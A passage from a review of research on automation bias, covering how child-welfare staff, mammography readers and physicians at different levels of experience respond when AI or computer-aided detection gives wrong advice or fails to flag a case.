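General knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference. The cadets had much higher background scores, but those scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians and received a small course bonus, and they may have tried harder. They were still officers in training, so the comparison cannot show the effect of years of service.

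Neither aircraft experiment tested omission errors caused by a silent aid, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. The researchers also pooled false all-clears, in which the AI called an enemy aircraft friendly, with false alarms.

### Child-welfare staff and wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study staff who faced real errors on the job. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that showed a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. It also labelled some high-risk reports as mandatory to investigate, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. The fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated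 what the tool should have shown and compared this with the workers' decisions.

Workers overrode 43% of the tool's wrong mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so they were somewhat better than chance at picking out the false ones. They still sent 57% of the wrongly labelled reports for investigation. Not all of these were commission errors, because the corrected score was itself only a prediction and a caller might have given good reasons to investigate. There is also no unaided baseline, because the researchers could not work out which reports from before August 2016 the fault would have affected.

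The workers were better at avoiding omission errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations largely supported their judgment. More than half of the underrated families they referred later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated however low the displayed score was.

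Workers did this while still using the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers still heard the details of each call and could look up the family's records, which were often correct where the tool's inputs were not. The workers had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. The researchers did not compare workers by length of service, and they leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would catch as many of its errors.

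## Missed cancers when computer-aided detection stays silent

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a risk score was too low. Professionals who read screening mammograms seem to have been worse at catching cancers that computer-aided detection failed to mark, and in one analysis the performance of the most accurate readers fell the most.

### How an unmarked mammogram becomes reassurance

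In breast screening, a reader examines X-ray images of both breasts and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which US regulators first approved in 1998, was meant to stop readers from overlooking possible signs of cancer. The software searched each image for irregular masses and specks of calcium and marked suspicious areas. It did not assess whether a marked area was cancer. Readers were supposed to examine the images as usual before looking at the marks.

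The best-studied system, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers in one early evaluation, but it also placed about two marks on the average case. Most marks were therefore false alarms that readers had to dismiss, and a case with no marks stood out. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the software marks 90% of the cancers and leaves 27% of healthy women's images unmarked, then about 269 of every 1,000 cases have no marks, and at most 0.6 of those are cancers. The absence of marks therefore lowers the chance of cancer from about 1 in 170 to at most about 1 in 450.

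A reader who examines unmarked cases less carefully will therefore still judge nearly all of them correctly. The designers built the tool to point out cancers and didn't intend readers to use it to rule them out.

### Cancers that the software missed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers do when the software misses a cancer. They started from a UK trial by Paul Taylor and colleagues, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the CAD software ImageChecker. On average, the software neither helped nor harmed them. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software missed, too few to show how readers respond to these misses.

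Alberdi and colleagues put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The CAD software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly. In 11 others it had marked only harmless areas, and in nine it had marked nothing. Twenty readers from Taylor's trial judged the new set with CAD and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the original trial. The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD.

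| Type of case | Number of cases | Recall rate without CAD | Recall rate with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 13% | 8% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 18 | 12% | 6% |

Detection fell most for unmarked cancers, where the omission error rate was 25 percentage points higher with CAD. It was 13 points higher when the marks were in the wrong place. After six senior readers reviewed the images, knowing where each cancer was, Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers as probably undetectable by mammography. Recall of the remaining unmarked cancers was still lower with CAD (33% against 54%), but only five were left.

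The aided and unaided readers were different people and were not randomly assigned to their groups. Alberdi and colleagues considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, although 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers. The others were radiographers and breast clinicians.

The aided readers also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when the software had marked the cancer correctly. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects a difference between the groups, the harm from CAD shrinks to about 16 points for unmarked cancers and 4 points for those marked in the wrong place. This correction is rough because the 9-point gap could itself be due to chance.

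A 2006 US experiment avoided the problem by having the same 19 radiologists read mammograms with and without CAD. Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, reports that their sensitivity for cancers the software had not marked fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it. Sensitivity for marked cancers hardly changed (82.7% and 83.1%). The cases and readers differed from the British ones, so the results are not directly comparable, but 7 points is probably a more realistic estimate of the harm than 25.

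### Why readers missed the unmarked cancers

The bottom row of the table supports the idea that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. Among healthy women whose images were unmarked, readers with CAD wrongly recalled half as many as readers without it, a statistically significant difference. Alberdi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Taylor's trial. When readers were unsure about a healthy woman after reading her images without CAD, they tended to move towards the correct decision with it. The same reassurance could have spared healthy women a recall and led readers to miss cancers.

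Readers might have missed the unmarked cancers because they searched less carefully once they saw no marks. They might also have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. In that case they were using CAD to diagnose, which it could not do. Recall decisions alone don't show which of these happened. The instruction to examine the films before looking at the marks could have helped only with the first problem.

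Experience with the tool may have made things worse. All 20 aided readers had used ImageChecker in Taylor's trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, which the researchers deliberately did not tell them. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

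### Weaker evidence that false marks mislead readers

The 2004 experiment showed no sign of commission errors. With CAD, readers recalled slightly fewer of the healthy women whose images carried false marks. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) looked for subtler effects in the paper forms from Taylor's trial. The readers had drawn each area of concern on a diagram and scored how suspicious it was, which let the researchers compare how the same 50 people judged the same area with and without a mark.

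When the software marked a harmless area, readers were 12.3 percentage points more likely to note it on the form and 4.9 points more likely to rate it suspicious enough to justify a recall. These are commission errors in judging a spot on an image, but among the 45 less obvious cancers, readers recalled women solely because of harmless areas just as often with CAD as without it, 196 times each.

Every woman in this reanalysis had cancer somewhere in her images, so it could not measure the main harm from false marks, which is the unnecessary recall of healthy women. Taylor's trial included healthy women and found no significant change in specificity.

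The forms also confirmed that missing marks affect readers' judgments. Readers were 3.7 points less likely to rate a cancerous area suspicious with CAD than without it if the area had no correct mark, and 2.0 points more likely if it had one. The benefit and the harm largely cancelled out, which explains why Taylor and colleagues found no average effect even though readers responded to the marks. Like the US experiment, this comparison used the same people in both conditions and found a smaller effect of missing marks than the 2004 comparison did.

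The 196 recalls for harmless areas also suggest a flaw in the 2004 experiment, which counted any recall of a woman with cancer as correct. No aided reader recalled either of two women whose cancers the senior reviewers considered invisible, but six unaided readers recalled one and four recalled the other. The unaided readers were probably reacting to something else in the images, so part of the fall from 46% to 21% may reflect fewer lucky recalls.

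### The most accurate readers lost the most

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), the researchers returned to Taylor's trial to see whether the effect of CAD depended on measured skill. They scored each reader's performance without CAD:

*skill score = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled*

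A reader who recalls everyone or recalls at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers also rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They used regression to estimate how CAD changed the chance of recall for each combination of skill and difficulty, and chose cut-offs where the effect appeared to change direction.

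| | Less accurate readers, easier cancers | Most accurate readers, difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 44 | 6 |
| Cancers | 45 | 15 |
| Sensitivity without CAD | 89.8% | 40.4% |
| Change with CAD | +1.6 points | −14.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | +0.3 to +2.8 | −25.7 to −3.4 |

Without CAD, the six most accurate readers recalled 40.4% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 recalled 29.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With CAD, the six readers' sensitivity fell to about 26%, so their skill did not protect them from missing more cancers.

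A plausible reason for this is that the lack of a mark can only dissuade readers from reporting an abnormality they have noticed. A very good reader may notice a faint abnormality that a less accurate reader would miss anyway, then hesitate and dismiss it because the aid didn't mark it. Skill could therefore reduce the total number of missed cancers and still leave a reader with more correct detections to lose when the aid fails.

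This result is intriguing, but it is weak evidence. The 14.5-point drop amounts to about 13 fewer correct recalls in the six readers' 89 judgments of difficult cancers. The other 44 readers gained about 32 correct recalls in 1,977 judgments of easier ones. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, which makes a striking difference between groups easier to find.

Regression to the mean is another concern. Readers changed about 28% of their decisions between the two sessions in Taylor's trial, so chance played a large part. Readers chosen for an unusually good first performance will tend to do worse the second time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). That is not very reassuring, since the correlation was close to significant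 and luck can matter with six readers. The 2008 reanalysis reduced the problem by averaging each reader's skill over both conditions, and the top 10–20% of readers still did worse with CAD on moderately difficult cancers.

However, the 2008 finding concerned cancers that the software had marked correctly, so missing marks cannot explain it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may distract very good readers, or that these readers see so many false marks that they learn to distrust any marked area that looks only slightly suspicious. In the 2013 analysis, the software had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, which would fit with omission errors. But when the researchers analysed the marked and unmarked cancers separately, the six readers' losses were not significant in either group.

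Skill here also means accuracy in the trial, not years of practice. All 50 readers worked in the national screening programme and read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so even the less accurate ones were far from novices. Unlike the 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, none of these studies compared readers by length of experience.

### Routine screening in the United States

Seven of 43 mammography facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily be chance because there were only 156 cancers after the change. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

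In these clinics, unlike in the British experiments, the clearest harm was to healthy women. Commission errors in response to false marks could explain this, but the data do not show whether the extra recalls concerned marked areas. Other changes at the seven facilities could also have contributed. The effects showed no sign of fading as the radiologists got used to the software, which the facilities had used for 18 months on average.

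Later US results were less worrying. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, describes a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006. At the 25 centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* describes a further US study of 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009, in which specificity was almost the same with and without CAD, while sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it.

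None of these figures measures how readers respond when the software leaves a cancer unmarked. Overall sensitivity combines the cancers that the software marked with those it missed, so it can hide a drop in how many of the missed cancers readers find if they find more of the marked ones.

### A better overall result in Sweden

Modern AI has done much better than the older software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI support also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion*.

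The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after readers have cleared a woman's mammogram. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results make a large overall increase in missed cancers unlikely.

They do not show how often radiologists miss a cancer because the AI has missed it. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

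*overall sensitivity = (share of cancers flagged × sensitivity on flagged cancers) + (share not flagged × sensitivity on unflagged cancers)*

The invented figures below show how an improvement like the Swedish one could arise with or without omission errors caused by the AI.

| Cancers found | Without AI | With AI, no harm from silence | With AI, harm from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 85 that the AI flags | 68 | 75 | 78 |
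| Of 15 that the AI misses | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total of 100 | 74 | 81 | 81 |

In the last column, readers find half as many of the unflagged cancers as they would without AI, yet the total is still 7 points higher. Gommers and colleagues broke sensitivity down by the women's age, breast density and cancer type, but not by whether the AI had flagged the cancer or by the radiologists' experience.

Researchers could run the AI on the control group's images afterwards and compare how many low-scoring cancers each group's radiologists had found. Even this would not isolate automation bias, because the AI score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that two radiologists read examinations with the highest score of 10 and one radiologist read the rest. In the control group, two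 radiologists read every examination. A low-scoring cancer might therefore be missed because the score reassured the radiologist, or because there was no second radiologist.

Cancers that computer-aided detection misses are rare as a share of all examinations. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of seven studies, reports a pooled false-negative proportion of 0.12% when only the higher scores from one widely used system count as positive. At that rate, a programme that screens a million women could expect about 1,200 such misses.

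Even a careful reader could not have found every cancer that the AI missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the earlier images of 46 interval cancers, knowing that cancer had later appeared. The AI had scored 19 of them as low risk. The radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 12 of those 19, which leaves seven that a reader might have caught. Counting every cancer that the AI misses as a possible omission error would therefore exaggerate the problem, as the invisible cancers in the 2004 experiment also did.

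A more direct test is to show radiologists a first opinion that researchers know is wrong. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms after seeing the marks of a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. In 32 of the 52 cases where the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader missed it too. The same radiologists did not also read the mammograms on their own, so we can't tell how many of the 32 they would have missed anyway. The total also combines cases where the first reader was an AI with cases where it was a person.

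The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues, with about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI. But Sossavi and colleagues found that this was mainly because the readers rejected the AI's false alarms, so their scepticism may have offered much less protection when the AI had marked nothing. The four readers had between 3 and 18 years of experience, but the group was too small to show whether the more experienced ones were better at noticing what the AI had missed.

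## Three experience groups reading mammograms with a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared readers using AI by length of experience, which the studies of computer-aided detection had not done. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. All three groups did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, and the very experienced group did the least badly.

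### The BI-RADS scale

Radiologists in the United States and some other countries report mammograms on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), an article for patients, lists the BI-RADS categories.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Needs more imaging before the radiologist can choose a category |
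| 1 | No noticeable abnormality |
| 2 | Benign finding |
| 3 | Probably benign, but needs a recheck before the next annual mammogram |
| 4 | Suspicious abnormality that could be cancer |
| 5 | Looks like cancer and probably is |
| 6 | A biopsy has already proved cancer |

The category guides what happens next, though it is not a diagnosis. A woman moved from category 2 to 3 comes back early for another examination, and one moved from 3 to 4 will usually have a biopsy. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 matter less. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) treated categories 1 and 2 as clinically interchangeable, and both 4 and 5 normally lead to a biopsy.

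On the BI-RADS scale, an AI suggestion that is too high can lead to a commission error, and one that is too low can lead to an omission error. When accuracy is measured on this scale, every wrong category counts as an error, even if it would not change the woman's care.

### What the radiologists did

The researchers simulated the AI by choosing the suggestions themselves and presenting them in a program that appeared to analyse each mammogram. The program then displayed its result with a heatmap (a coloured overlay showing suspicious areas). The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

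The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The years of experience below come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and apparently cover all radiology. The months of mammography experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

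| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Mean experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Mean experience of mammography | 5 months | 13 months | 129.6 months |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |
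| Wrong-advice cases rated correctly, out of 12 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The article for patients gives the inexperienced group's mammography experience as zero to two months, which would be compatible with a mean of five months if a few members had much more. Either way, the "moderately experienced" radiologists had read mammograms for only about a year, which put them far closer to the beginners than to the top group, whose average was nearly 11 years. The study therefore provides little evidence about radiologists with experience between those two levels.

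When the AI's suggestion was wrong, a typical inexperienced reader got between two and three cases out of 12 right, and a typical very experienced reader got five or six. The published percentages fit 11 cases per reader better than 12. They exactly match 24 correct ratings out of 121, 30 out of 121 and 25 out of 55, and no whole number of correct ratings on 12 cases per reader produces any of them. The researchers may have left one case out of the analysis, which would not change the conclusions.

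Readers who copied every suggestion would have scored 100% when the AI was right and 0% when it was wrong, and no group's average was close to that. Even the inexperienced readers departed from correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes Dratsch and colleagues' worry that radiologists who trust an AI might "start mindlessly following" it. The AI heavily influenced the readers in the experiment, but most were evidently still looking at the images.

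### Did wrong advice harm beginners more?

Part of each difference (60, 57 and 37 points) comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the differences are larger than the increase in errors caused by wrong suggestions. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged.

The top row of percentages is a poor substitute for a baseline. All three groups scored about 80% when the suggestion was right, but a correct suggestion helps a weak reader more than a strong one, so the suggestions could have hidden a difference in skill. It would be surprising if radiologists with five months of mammography were as accurate as those with 11 years.

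A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader copies the suggestion in a share *p* of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is right with probability *a*. If the cases are equally difficult, then:

*accuracy with right advice = p + (1 − p) × a*

*accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − p) × a*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the difference in accuracy, *p*, which is the share of cases in which the reader copied the advice. Dividing the accuracy with wrong advice by (1 − *p*) gives *a*, the reader's implied accuracy without advice.

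| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions copied | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| Implied accuracy without advice | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Actual accuracy with wrong advice | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Implied excess error rate | 30 points | 32 points | 26 points |

On these assumptions, the very experienced readers copied the AI much less often, but they would have been right more often without it. Wrong advice therefore added roughly the same number of errors in each group. Experience still looks protective if we measure the share of correct answers lost, which equals the share copied.

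The model is crude because readers probably copy more when they are unsure, and the 12 wrong-advice mammograms may have been harder or easier than the others. Its figures show that the results are compatible with either nearly equal harm in all three groups or much greater harm to beginners, but they are not estimates of what the radiologists would have done alone. Each reader saw different mammograms under right and wrong advice, and none without advice. On the question of experience, *Augmentation or erosion* is therefore too generous when it credits the experiment with strong internal validity for comparing each reader with themselves.

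Whatever the cause, inexperienced readers were still much more likely than very experienced ones to report a wrong category when the suggestion was wrong.

### Suggestions that were too high and too low

Dratsch and colleagues also scored how biased each reader's ratings were. When the AI suggested a category that was too high, the mean score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced group differed significantly from both other groups (p = 0.044 and p = 0.009). These scores are the study's most direct evidence that inexperienced readers are more prone to automation bias, and they concern commission errors.

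The abstract reports no bias scores or group differences for suggestions that were too low. The accuracy figures combine suggestions that were too high with those that were too low, so the very experienced readers' advantage could have come entirely from rejecting the ones that were too high. The study therefore doesn't show that experience protects radiologists from omission errors.

The results for the moderately experienced radiologists are another reason for doubt. Their bias score was much lower than the beginners' when the AI's suggestion was too high, yet they rated only slightly more of the wrong-advice cases correctly (24.8% against 19.8%). They may have resisted some high suggestions but then chosen another wrong category. Or they may have done no better than the beginners, and perhaps worse, when the suggestion was too low.

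### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own BI-RADS ratings a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They were less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups. Dratsch and colleagues suggest this may make them more vulnerable to wrong suggestions.

That is plausible, and a beginner with those beliefs would be reasonable to defer to the AI. The mistake was overrating the AI, which was wrong in 12 of the 50 cases, and the ten correct suggestions at the start had encouraged this. But confidence, skill and experience tend to rise together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. Skitka's students relied heavily on an aid whose accuracy they underestimated, so people can follow a machine without overrating it.

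Dratsch proposed showing users how certain the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment tested none of these. In the cockpit research, instructions meant to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

### A small top group and an artificial AI

The very experienced group had only five radiologists, but chance alone is unlikely to explain their higher accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 38 percentage points for their advantage over the inexperienced group. The 5-point difference between the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups could easily be due to chance (about −6 to 16). These intervals account for variation between readers but not for the small number of mammograms. They also can't show whether the five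 were typical of radiologists with long careers or were unusually skilled or sceptical of AI.

Simulating the AI let the researchers decide exactly when it would be wrong, but its errors might not resemble those of a real product, which may fail mostly on images that people also find difficult. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the readings had no clinical consequences and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in practice. Real mammography AI does miss cancers far less often than that, but *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports false-positive proportions between 11% and 72%, depending on the score that counts as positive. Frequent errors might also have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be of a better system, in which case the experiment would understate their bias.

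Radiologists disagree about BI-RADS categories, which complicates the scoring. Even when the suggestion matched the reference category, the very experienced radiologists chose a different one 18% of the time. Some of the "wrong" suggestions may therefore have been defensible, especially if they were only one category away. Accepting category 3 for a borderline finding whose reference category is 2 is a different kind of error from dismissing an obvious cancer. Such disagreement can hardly explain the fall in beginners' accuracy from about 80% to 20%, but it makes the clinical meaning of that fall uncertain.

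### A larger experiment by some of the same researchers

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, including Dratsch, ran a similar experiment with 92 radiologists from Europe and Iran. Each rated both breasts on 15 mammograms. Of the 30 AI suggestions, four were too high and four too low. The radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestions, which they did for 84% of the mammograms.

They chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. When they didn't look at the suggestion, they were right 61% of the time. This is at best a rough baseline, because readers chose when to look, and their correct answers without looking were mostly about clearly normal or clearly abnormal breasts. The copying model implies a roughly similar accuracy without advice, 56%. With 61% as the baseline, wrong advice would account for about 33 points of the 50-point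 gap by lowering accuracy, and right advice for the other 17 by raising it.

Low suggestions seem to have had more influence than high ones. The radiologists' ratings were too low 73% of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when it was too high. The difference could come from the particular images, because there were four suggestions in each direction and no unaided ratings of the same breasts. Still, it suggests that the omission errors for which Dratsch's abstract gives no scores deserve at least as much attention as the commission errors.

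The researchers found no significant difference in average error between radiologists with more and less experience of mammography, or between those with more and less experience of AI or computer-aided detection. This is weaker evidence against an effect of experience than it sounds. Average errors were only 0.05 and 0.06 categories for radiologists with low and high experience of such tools, even though more than a third of all ratings were wrong, because ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. The wrong suggestions were also balanced between too high and too low, so a radiologist who followed all of them would have had an average error close to zero, as would one who made no mistakes.

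In the detailed breakdown, radiologists followed suggestions downwards about equally often regardless of how many mammograms they read each week or how recently they had read one. Following suggestions upwards also showed no pattern by experience, unlike in Dratsch's experiment. However, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues measured experience by volume and recency, not years of practice, and more than half of their participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

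The study also tested whether heatmaps and charts of the features behind each AI suggestion, or videos about the strengths or weaknesses of medical AI, would reduce diagnostic errors. None of them made a significant difference.

### False alarms with an unaided baseline

The closest later counterpart to Dratsch's design is a brain imaging study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). It used real commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, read 20 scans twice, once with the AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. As in Dratsch's experiment, they first saw a few examples in which the AI was right. The software raised a false alarm on ten of the scans.

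| Spots the AI wrongly marked | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated certainly normal without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Rated certainly normal with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |

The changes were statistically significant only in the inexperienced group. The three groups judged these spots almost identically without the AI, so baseline skill can't easily explain the result, though it might explain the one in the mammography experiment. This strengthens the case that beginners are more susceptible to false-positive advice. But each group had only three people, so one or two unusually trusting residents could have produced much of the difference.

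The same beginners gained the most from the AI when it was right. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups were already finding at least 94%. A hospital that kept the software away from junior staff would avoid some unnecessary MRI scans but miss more aneurysms.

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many readers in the study assumed that the AI's makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. Two also said they would feel obliged to follow up the AI's marks for legal reasons, even when they doubted them. Experienced radiologists might therefore act in practice on the kind of false alarms they rejected in the experiment.

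### Wrong all-clears

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested advice in both directions on 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging placement. They read 15 invented cases, each with ChatGPT's written description of the patient and imaging findings and an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, each resident saw either a right or a wrong estimate, chosen at random, and then recommended what to do next.

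| Correct recommendations | Early residents | Advanced residents |
|---|---|---|
| Benign case, right estimate | 76% | 96% |
| Benign case, estimate too high | 48% | 92% |
| Malignant case, right estimate | 92% | 88% |
| Malignant case, estimate too low | 48% | 96% |

Early residents' accuracy on malignant cases fell by 44 points when the estimate was too low, while advanced residents' accuracy did not fall. Early residents also did worse on benign cases when the estimate was too high, but that difference was not significant. Advanced residents were better at recognising bad advice. Their median confidence in the estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 among early residents.

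This is the best evidence among these experiments that training protects against omission errors, but it covers only one kind of omission. The written case already described the suspicious finding, so residents could dismiss it but could not miss it by failing to search the image. That may be why the advanced residents did much better than Dratsch's moderately experienced radiologists, who chose the right category for only a quarter of the wrong-advice mammograms. The scoring was also more lenient, since it grouped the BI-RADS categories into three bands. Like Dratsch's experiment, this one had no cases without advice, so some of the 44 points reflect help from correct estimates.

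Experienced readers did much worse on real images. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British national screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with commercial AI. For 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. For 14 healthy women whose images carried false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so there was no sign of commission errors.

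*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser noted this contrast in a commentary on the study, saying that experienced readers judged false alarms well but were vulnerable to missed cancers. The results may exaggerate the contrast. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so some of its "false alarms" had low scores that could reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without the AI, but only two did with it. The AI may have made readers more reluctant to recall anyone, which would produce both fewer false alarms and more missed cancers.

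Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. In cases where the AI had missed the cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47 times a second). This small change seems unlikely to explain such a large fall in sensitivity by itself. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

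AI may influence radiologists much less on ordinary cases. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten residents rated 223 breasts before and after seeing an AI's output, and changed the category in only 9.7% of readings. Of the breasts that expert consensus placed in category 4 or above, the residents identified 72.0% before seeing the output and 82.3% after. The experiment did not isolate the effect of wrong advice, and choosing a category first may have made the residents less willing to change it.

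The British screening readers had long experience, but their sensitivity still fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. Taib and colleagues did not test beginners on the same images. Beginners might have lost more sensitivity because they trusted the AI more, or lost less because they would have found fewer of those cancers on their own.

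## Chest X-ray experiments with radiologists and other physicians

Emergency physicians and hospital doctors also read chest X-rays, often before a radiologist does. Researchers can therefore give radiologists and less specialised doctors the same images with the same wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists only with other radiologists.

### The same advice for radiologists and other physicians

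In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians in the second group read chest X-rays regularly but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays online, with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was wrong for two cases, chosen at random, and right for the other six.

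Human experts prepared all the advice. The researchers told some participants that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. They described both sources as performing as well as experts.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Correct with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
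| Accepted both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 17% |

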